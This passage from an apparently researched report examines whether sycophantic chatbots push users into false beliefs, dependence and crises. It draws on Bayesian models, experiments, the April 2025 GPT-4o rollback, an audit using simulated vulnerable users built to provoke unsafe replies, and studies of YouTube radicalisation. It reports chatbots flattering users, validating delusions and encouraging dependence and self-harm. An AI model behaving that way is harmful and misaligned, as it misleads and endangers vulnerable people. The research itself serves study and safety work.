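A report for the falsehood has a probability of 3/5 if the falsehood is correct and 2/5 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the falsehood by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. A report for the truth divides them by 1.5. A user who starts from even odds and receives 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth reaches odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.2%. With 11 more, the odds would be 86 to 1, just short of 99%.

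Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of π, from 0 (an impartial chatbot) to 1 (an always sycophantic one). They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With the impartial chatbot, a spiral requires a long run of misleading evidence, and the probability of one is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, however long the conversation lasts. With the always sycophantic chatbot, half the users spiralled, because it only confirmed what they happened to say. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

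The rules of the model also show when a conversation begins to feed on itself. If *p* is the user's current confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next report supports the falsehood is

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × *p*.

At π = 0.5, the chance that a report supports the falsehood is 45% for an undecided user and 65% for one who is already 90% sure of it. Once the user's confidence passes 60%, most reports support the falsehood, and the user tends to grow more certain. If π is below 1/6, the chance stays under 50% even for a user who is completely sure. Users then tend to return to the truth, and a spiral requires bad luck.

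Real chatbots may be on either side of that line. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement that puts π between 50% and 70% for leading models. But in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues described earlier, the share of messages that drew undue agreement ranged from under 1% to 48%. The two measurements count different things, and neither corresponds exactly to π.

The user in the model has no source of information besides the chatbot. Suppose a friend also supplies one honest piece of evidence in every round, as reliable as the chatbot's. The chatbot's reports then have to support the falsehood more than 60% of the time to outweigh the friend's evidence, which requires π to be above 1/3. One such friend doubles the sycophancy needed to sustain a spiral, which suggests why isolation might matter.

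Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that never lies but can choose which truth to report. In their vaccine example, it could mention a child's real allergic reaction and leave out a study that found no link with autism. This chatbot caused fewer spirals, but still significantly more than an impartial one, even at π = 0.1. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, so the chatbot can often report supporting evidence without inventing any. By the same calculation as before, π has to exceed about 0.42 before truthful reports can favour the falsehood on balance.

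### What a correct view of the chatbot changes

The paper's title says that spirals occur "even in ideal Bayesians", but the user described so far is ideal only in that they calculate perfectly. They wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial, so they can reason correctly and still reach false conclusions.

Chandra and colleagues therefore added an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works but not how sycophantic it is. This user starts by treating every level of sycophancy (π) from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about the chatbot and the claim at the same time. Spirals became much rarer, though they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate fell, because heavy sycophancy is easy to notice. A sycophantic chatbot that said only true things misled informed users more often than one that lied,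 presumably because selective truth is harder to detect.

A theorem called Ville's inequality limits how often an informed user can spiral. Each reply multiplies the user's odds in favour of the falsehood by

(chance of that reply if the falsehood is correct) ÷ (chance of that reply if the truth is correct).

The average of this factor weights its value for each possible reply by that reply's real chance of occurring. If the user's view of the chatbot is right, that chance equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves the sum of the chances of all possible replies if the falsehood were true, which is 1. With the impartial chatbot, for example, the average is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 1.

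On average, then, the odds do not grow, just as a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games does not gain money on average. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $99 is at most 1 in 99, because a higher chance would push their average holdings above $1. Likewise, an informed user who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 for the falsehood, however long the conversation lasts.

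The naive user has no such protection, because their probabilities are wrong. If the chatbot is always sycophantic and the user is 90% sure of the falsehood, their odds on it are multiplied by an average of 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.42 each round.

The 1% limit is an average over every level of π, since the informed user considers all of them possible. The rate can therefore be higher at some levels if it is lower at others. For example, it could be 2% across half the range if it were zero across the rest. The simulations fit this, with more spirals at low and middling levels of π than at high ones. With 10,000 conversations at each level, even a very small increase can be statistically significant, as a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% would be. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small, though they point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

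A perfect reasoner with a correct view of the chatbot is therefore fairly safe from becoming nearly certain of a falsehood. They are less safe if they act on weaker beliefs. If they would cancel a vaccination at 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, their chance of being misled to that point is at most 1 in 4. The risk also depends on the user's starting belief. Someone who already favours the falsehood at 4 to 1 has up to a 4% chance of reaching 99 to 1. So the model allows for a kind of predisposition, in the form of a prior belief, even though it doesn't include mental illness.

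Real users probably fall between the naive user and the informed one. Chandra and colleagues report that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

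Misjudging how a chatbot selects its replies is an ordinary gap in knowledge, so the model gives good reason to think that people without psychiatric weakness can be badly misled. But being misled is different from having a delusion. The psychiatric manual that Moore and colleagues quote defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence, whereas the beliefs of the model's user always do. Twelve more reports for the truth than for the falsehood would take a naive user's confidence in the falsehood from 99.2% back to 50%. The model can explain how someone arrives at a false belief, but not why a person might cling to it or stop sleeping because of it.

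### Experiments on ordinary adults

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 adults recruited online. Participants did a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule was that all three numbers must be even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". An example like 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it seems to confirm the guess but doesn't show which rule is correct.

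Participants went through three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and said how sure they were. There were five versions of the chatbot:

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
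| Showed even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game without special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule only a fifth as often as those who saw random examples. The ordinary chatbot also inflated their confidence about as much as chatbots explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. Which examples people see appears to matter more than praise alone, as in the case of the truthful sycophant, since the praising version did no worse than the ordinary one.

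The experiment has weaknesses. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that people would do worse with confirming examples than with contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant. About 16% of the people in the random group did not give a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% in the confirming group. If those who dropped out were mostly struggling, the random group's result looks better than it should. But even if all of them had failed, the random group's success rate would have been about a quarter.

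Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why this kind of feedback is unhelpful. If 30% of users start with the right hypothesis and each receives examples drawn from their own hypothesis, on average 30% will still hold the right one afterwards. But each user will become more certain as the examples accumulate, so most will grow more confident in a wrong hypothesis.

Batista and Griffiths summarise two other sets of experiments, on opinions and personal conflicts. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, rated the sycophantic replies as better, and were keener to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict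 and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. This last finding suggests that many ordinary people make the same mistake as the naive user in the Bayesian model.

These experiments are the best evidence that sycophancy affects people who were not selected for any weakness. But the effects, such as becoming surer that one was right in a quarrel, are far from clinical harm. The exposure was also much shorter. The median participant in the number puzzle finished in 5.4 minutes, whereas many of the harmed users' logs span more than a year.

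A small average effect could still matter a great deal at the extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that people's confidence in some odd belief follows a bell curve, and that those more than three standard deviations above the average, about 13.5 people in 10,000, are in danger. If a flattering chatbot moved everyone up by a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small effect, the number in danger would nearly double to about 25.6 in 10,000. An experiment with 557 participants could not detect the change, because it would include, on average, about one such person in either case.

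Whether anything like this happens depends on which people change. If people in the middle of the curve became a little more opinionated while those at the top stayed where they are, the average could shift by the same amount with no additional illness. To find out, researchers would have to follow far more people for much longer and look at the most extreme responses as well as the average.

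## Whether the same user fares differently with different systems

If harm came only from a lasting trait of the user, giving the same people a different chatbot would change little. OpenAI unintentionally set up a test of this in April 2025, when it released a new version of ChatGPT's model GPT-4o and withdrew it a few days later. The model changed twice, while the lasting traits of its hundreds of millions of users stayed the same.

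### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

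OpenAI blames the sycophancy on several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reward for the kinds of replies that users mark with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

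The most useful evidence comes from an A/B test that OpenAI ran before the release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reconstructs the episode for the New York Times. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot. As the Khaleej Times reprint of the article describes, OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of users and compared the results. Users preferred the replies of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

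Accounts differ on how much warning OpenAI had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model seemed "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. The company released it because users liked it.

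A/B tests normally assign users at random. If this one did, the version must have caused one group to come back more often, since the users' traits cannot explain the difference. But coming back daily is not in itself a harm, and neither account mentions any attempt to compare delusions or distress between the groups. OpenAI also concedes that the test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

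The withdrawal is much weaker evidence. Nobody has published a count of crises before, during and after the update. The new version was also in use for less than a week, whereas many harmful conversations last for months. The public backlash may also have prompted people to report experiences they would otherwise have kept private.

The update does not offer a clean comparison between versions either, because users went from a flattering model to a more flattering one and back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date one of the first signs of trouble to March, when Sam Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. In April, OpenAI restored the March version, which The Decoder notes had its own problems with sycophancy. Eugene Torres's crisis came in May, after the rollback.

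### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

A fairer comparison would have the same user talk to several systems, with no memory of the earlier ones. Researchers can do this by having language models play the users, since real people would remember. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a test called SIM-VAIL. "VAIL" stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", a conversation in which normally supportive replies strengthen the user's particular problem. For example, reassurance calms most people, but it can lead someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) to keep seeking more of it.

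Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six intents:

- to have a belief confirmed
- to get permission for a risky action, or help with it
- to get reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- to depend on the chatbot emotionally
- to play down symptoms
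- to glorify suffering or an extreme mental state

This gave 30 profiles. Each had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character and draw the chatbot into a clinically unsafe reply, without openly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the chatbot's "concerning behaviour" from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful), along with 12 other aspects of the conversation.

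To check the grading, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two doctors rating the same exchange agreed slightly less, at 0.41. The automated grader is therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but doctors are not very consistent about what counts as concerning. None of the 27 gave psychiatry as a specialty, though 17 named no specialty. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, rated a third of the full conversations and agreed with the grader more closely, at 0.73. The doctors also found 80% of the simulated users' messages broadly plausible or genuine.

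### What changed the scores

The choice of chatbot made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, which is almost the minimum. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that MIT researchers found a similar improvement at OpenAI, where a later ChatGPT model responded much better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

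For a later experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for conversations that continued after a reply scored at least 7. Two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations met this condition, compared with roughly 70% of the other eight chatbots' conversations, although all nine were tested with the same 30 profiles.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had an advantage because it also played the users and graded the individual replies. In a separate check, models graded their own conversations 0.9 points more leniently than other models did, which is probably too little to explain the gap. When GPT-5 played the users and did the grading instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.90. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the 3.02 came from the original graders, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

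The simulated user's condition and intent also affected the scores. Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. Glorifying extreme states, depending on the chatbot and seeking support for risky actions drew the worst replies, while seeking reassurance drew the mildest. The effect of the condition often depended on the intent. For example, users with OCD mostly got safe replies, but not when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky.

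The sizes of these effects can be roughly compared. For each factor, Weilnhammer and colleagues report an F value, which compares the variation that goes with the factor to the variation between repeated runs of the same conversation. F is an average over the factor's degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons it allows (eight for nine chatbots, for example), so multiplying F by the degrees of freedom gives the total variation that goes with the factor. The products below were calculated for this report from the published values and do not appear in the paper.

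| Source of variation in the scores | F | Degrees of freedom | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 102.4 | 8 | 819 |
| Vulnerability | 105.72 | 4 | 423 |
| Vulnerability × intent | 17.42 | 20 | 348 |
| Vulnerability × intent × chatbot | 1.6 | 160 | 256 |
| Vulnerability × chatbot | 4.65 | 32 | 149 |
| Intent | 26.68 | 5 | 133 |
| Intent × chatbot | 2.31 | 40 | 92 |

By chance alone, each factor's product would be about equal to its degrees of freedom. Most of the 256 for the three-way combination is therefore noise, but almost none of the 819 for the chatbot is.

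The chatbot has the largest single effect, about twice that of vulnerability. But each simulated user combines a vulnerability with an intent, and the effects that depend only on those two add up to about 905. By that measure, the user mattered slightly more than the chatbot. However, more than half of the 905 involves intent, which is not a lasting trait, since a depressed person may want reassurance one day and permission to quit a job the next.

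The three rows that combine the chatbot with the user add up to 497, about 265 more than chance would produce. The difference between chatbots therefore depended on the user, though less than one might expect if harm required both a bad system and a particular kind of user. The two Grok models scored close to the others when the user had OCD but far worse when the user had mania. Some of this interaction is unavoidable on a scale with a minimum of 1, because a chatbot that scores near the minimum with everyone can't vary much from user to user.

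All these sizes depend on which chatbots and profiles the researchers included, for the reason Lewontin gave about dividing up causes. If they had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 with two middling models, for example, the 819 would have been smaller.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran 162 conversations with simulated users who had the same six intents but were psychologically healthy. The chatbots' scores were significantly lower. The scores rated the chatbots' behaviour, although someone who attributes harm to the user would also predict this result. The same chatbot either replied more safely to a healthy user or gave replies that would do a healthy user less harm. A vulnerability can therefore raise the risk partly by changing what the system does.

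The kind of risk also varied with the user's condition. With mania and psychosis, the risks tended to be more overt and included support for harming others. With depression, OCD and insecure attachment, chatbots more often encouraged dependence or helped users avoid things. When depressed users romanticised their suffering, the conversations shifted towards enabling self-harm. A company that tested only for delusions would miss many of these risks.

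### What one message can change

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The grader scored each exchange separately, so later replies did not score worse just because of what had come before. But the simulated user planned every message to produce a failure, so part of the increase may come from that user pushing harder.

A statistical analysis sorted all 810 conversations into four groups. Risk stayed low in one, built up gradually in another, jumped after the first exchange and stayed high in a third, and rose and then fell in the fourth. The groups overlap considerably, with a separation score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 means completely distinct. Still, a test of only the opening reply would miss the gradual cases.

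To find out what drives the rise, the researchers took the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and rewrote the user's message just before it to be calmer, while keeping the same person and tone. They had the chatbot answer the calmer message, and also answer the original again, because a reply chosen for being unusually bad tends to be milder on a second attempt, whatever the user wrote. The calmer message led to much safer replies than the original did.

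In a separate experiment, the researchers left the user's message unchanged and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. Both versions of the conversation then continued, with the same models playing user and chatbot. The chatbot's next reply was safer after the replacement, and the difference persisted over five exchanges without clearly fading, though it averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Relative to how much the results varied, rewriting the user's message had about four times the immediate effect. The comparison is uneven because a calmer user message directly affects the reply that follows, while a safer reply has to act through the user's next message, and this user was still trying to cause a failure.

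These experiments support the feedback loop described earlier, because changing a message on either side changed the conversation. They also suggest that one good reply is not enough with a determined user. The experiments could not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, because only two of its conversations were bad enough to repair.

The test has serious limits as evidence of harm. Real users rarely try to make a chatbot fail, so the scores probably overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversations. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the ranking is out of date, but the results still show that chatbots can differ this much.

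Most importantly, the scores measure what the chatbot said, not what happened to anyone. A user can still become ill when the replies are safer. For example, the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT relapsed while using GPT-5, largely without its encouragement. Studies need real participants to find out whether the system affects people's health.

### Voice, text and the time people spend

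*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. One group typed, another spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and another to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Within each group, participants talked about personal matters, impersonal ones, or whatever they liked. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

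A March 2025 paper reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and slightly less dependent, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. A revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise write that voice mode made no difference.

There is good reason to distrust the early result, because it compared people who had used the chatbot for the same length of time, and the assigned version affected how long they used it. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those who typed. At any given number of minutes, the comparison would therefore match an unusually keen typist with an ordinary voice user. Keen users may differ from others in many ways, and random assignment no longer balances those differences between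 the groups.

Participants' starting points predicted the outcomes much better than the chatbot version they were given. People who were lonely at the start were mostly lonely at the end, with a coefficient of 0.88, where 1 would mean that each extra point at the start went with one extra point at the end. The coefficient was 0.87 for time with other people and 0.76 for emotional dependence. This fits the view that lasting differences between people matter, but four weeks is too short to tell a trait from a long-running circumstance such as a recent divorce. Dependence was also first measured after a week of use, so the chatbot could already have affected it.

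People who had used companion chatbots before became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and people with a strong tendency to become attached to others became lonelier. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory, and they measured trust only at the end of the study, so trust could be a result of dependence.

In the trial, heavier use was associated with more loneliness, less time with other people and more dependence, whichever version people had. But participants chose how long to talk, from about one minute a day to almost 28, so these problems may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

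Systems may still matter, even though the trial found no difference between versions. All the versions were GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safety training, and the researchers did not deliberately vary how much it agreed with people. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused these changes.

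### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

A larger British trial varied the chatbot's behaviour much more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. Participants talked to Meta's open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. The vector made the chatbot more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous, apparently emotional and interested in a bond with the user.

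The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely warm), with about 400 people at each. A strength of 0 left the model unchanged. The researchers chose this method over written instructions partly because users could not persuade the chatbot to change its manner. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

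The system clearly changed how people felt about it. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold settings |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
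| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on the chatbot for problems or advice | +2.7 |

Random assignment spread lasting traits evenly across the groups, so those traits cannot explain these differences. Adjusting for age, income, disability and participants' earlier attitudes to AI did not change the conclusions. The view that harm is only a property of the user is therefore wrong for attachment, at least if attachment counts as the first step towards dependence.

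Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and people liked the +1 setting less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot before the servers closed, and 44% did, with no average difference between warm and cold versions. Of those with the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

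The steering vector may also have changed more than warmth. The model's sycophancy scores on standard tests rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Some of the attachment might therefore come from flattery and some from friendliness, and the trial cannot separate the two.

Participants enjoyed the chatbots less over time but grew more attached to them. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4. Sadness at the end of the week rose over the month. Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, because they liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more. The researchers calculate that one additional user shows these signs for every 23 given a warm system instead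 of a cold one.

The published figures imply dependency rates of about 25% with the warm systems and 21% with the cold ones. So the system made a difference, but most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The implied rates are about 27% for warm chatbots that discussed personal matters and 18% for cold ones that discussed politics. "Dependency" here means only that one rating went down and another went up, which falls far short of a diagnosis.

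The trial provides less information about who is most easily affected. In the year before it began, a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support, mostly general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Younger people and heavy AI users were more likely to have done so. This shows who seeks out such conversations. To find out who is changed by them, researchers would have to compare the effect of warmth in, for example, lonely and sociable participants. Adjusting the overall result for such characteristics does not make that comparison.

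The trial found no effect of warmth on mental health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score, and the difference between warm and cold systems was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For loneliness and social contact, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Whether the system remembered earlier conversations made no difference to either score.

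The topic of conversation had a small effect. After a month, the emotional health of people who discussed personal matters was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed politics. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the personal group was no worse off and the political group was somewhat better off. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

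These fairly precise null results are evidence against the idea that a warm chatbot noticeably harms the average user within a month. They provide little evidence about rare harm, because the two warm groups contained only about 800 people. If such a chatbot caused a crisis in one user out of 1,000 each month, there would be about a 45% chance of seeing no crisis among them.

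## What research on recommender systems and radicalisation shows

The debate about recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts to show each person, is older than the one about chatbots. Critics said these systems turned ordinary viewers into extremists. Others replied that extremists look for extreme content and would find it anyway. The evidence is better than it is for chatbots because researchers have recorded people's viewing for months and randomly assigned thousands of people to different feeds.

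In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known accusation, writing in the New York Times that YouTube's recommendations may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* repeats some of Tufekci's examples. During the 2016 presidential campaign, YouTube suggested videos featuring white supremacists and Holocaust deniers to people who had watched videos of Donald Trump. After videos of Bernie Sanders, it suggested ones about left-wing conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks.

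In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company said this halved the watch time such videos got from recommendations. The YouTube studies below all use data from after the change, so they cannot test what Tufekci said about the earlier system. YouTube's figure gives the accusation some support, because it implies that recommendations had been producing much of that watch time. But viewers may have found the same videos by other routes afterwards, and the figure doesn't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

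### Following every recommendation

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that pose as viewers. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds per video, and then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

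The researchers estimated a video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed *R* well-known figures on the right and *L* on the left, the slant was (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*), which runs from −1 to +1. At both extremes, the average slant shifted by a tiny but statistically significant amount over the 20 steps. It rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for the right-wing videos that the furthest-right sock puppets watched, and moved from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left.

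The share of recommendations for channels listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. That share is small, but 36.1% of the sock puppets came across at least one such recommendation. The lists are broad, with categories for socialists and religious conservatives as well as for QAnon. The published article supports a much weaker claim than an earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content".

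In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) had 1,639 people log in to their own accounts in autumn 2020 and click through recommendations. Some clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one. When people could choose, Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other users. The difference disappeared under the fixed rule, so these mild echo chambers came mainly from users' choices.

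The recommendations still had their own effect. The longer people followed them, the narrower the range of views in the recommended videos became, and the more it centred on moderately conservative content, whichever party the person supported. A system can therefore push everyone in the same direction without any predisposition on their part, although in this case it did not push them towards extremism.

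Audits of this kind show what YouTube would recommend to someone who accepted every suggestion. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click.

### Who watches extremist videos

Chen and colleagues recorded what people watched when they chose videos for themselves. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged both the videos they watched and the recommendations they saw. Only 6.1% watched any videos from extremist channels, while 15.4% watched at least one from an "alternative" channel, a category that roughly matches what other researchers call anti-woke. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

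Many participants had answered questions about their attitudes in 2018, and those answers predicted their viewing two years later. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range from 76 to 1,933 minutes. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of all views of such channels. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came through links from outside YouTube.

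The researchers also counted "rabbit holes", which they defined as cases where someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel of a more extreme type than the one they were watching, and did not already subscribe to any channel of that type. These cases made up only 0.01% of video visits but involved 3.0% of participants. The same share of roughly 258 million American adults would be nearly 8 million people in about five months, though many of them may have watched only one such video.

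An attitude measured in 2018 predicts the viewing two years later, and recommendations seldom introduce anyone to extremist channels. These findings seem to be strong evidence for locating the problem in the user, but the study did not measure attitudes before all exposure to YouTube. Chen and colleagues point out that by 2018 many participants could have spent years with YouTube's old recommendations, which may have made some of them more resentful and led them to the channels they later subscribed to.

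### Bots that copy a real viewer

A viewing history is a product of both the viewer's choices and the recommendations on offer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Most came from people who watched far-right videos, and 32 came from people who mainly watched centrist ones. Each history went through the same procedure:

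1. Four bots with separate accounts watch the same 60 videos as the real person, in the same order. YouTube then has the same viewing record for all four.
2. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three each watch 60 videos by following a rule. One always plays the top recommendation beside the current video, one picks at random from that list, and one picks at random from the homepage.
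4. The researchers subtract the partisanship of each rule-following bot's videos from that of the control's videos. They treat a positive difference as the person's own preference for partisan content.

The difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who mainly watched centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. Those viewers would have watched more moderate videos if they had followed the recommendations.

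In a second experiment, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to centrist ones. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the list beside the video after 30 to 40 centrist videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to YouTube after 2019, and the viewing histories they used exclude viewing on phones.

The method also cannot show what the person would have watched without a recommender, because the control bot repeats choices that the person made while YouTube was recommending videos. Suppose a viewer always clicks one of the three extreme videos in a list of 30 recommendations. A bot that picks at random will watch an extreme video 10% of the time, so the recommender will appear to moderate this viewer's tastes. But without the list, the viewer might never have found those videos. The experiment is therefore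 good evidence that blindly following YouTube's recommendations does not lead to extremism, but much weaker evidence that recommendations contribute nothing to what extreme viewers watch.

### The amplification paradox

Some audits find that recommendations drift towards extreme content, but viewing records suggest that recommendations rarely lead people to it. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) offer an explanation based on a simulation of 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each video has a value, or utility, for each user. Extreme videos have high utility for a few users and very little for everyone else. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories most resemble a given user's, then suggests 20 videos popular among them.

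In the first run, users pick from the suggestions at random, as an audit might. Whatever they start with, they see more and more far-left and far-right videos. For a user who starts with one far-right video, the far-right share of the recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. Far-right videos make up 12.5% of the catalogue (75 of 600), so the recommendations start close to that share and then exceed it.

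In the second run, users choose in proportion to each video's utility. To measure the recommender's effect, the researchers calculate how often each user would pick a topic if they could choose from the whole catalogue:

expected share of a topic = total utility of the topic's videos ÷ total utility of all videos.

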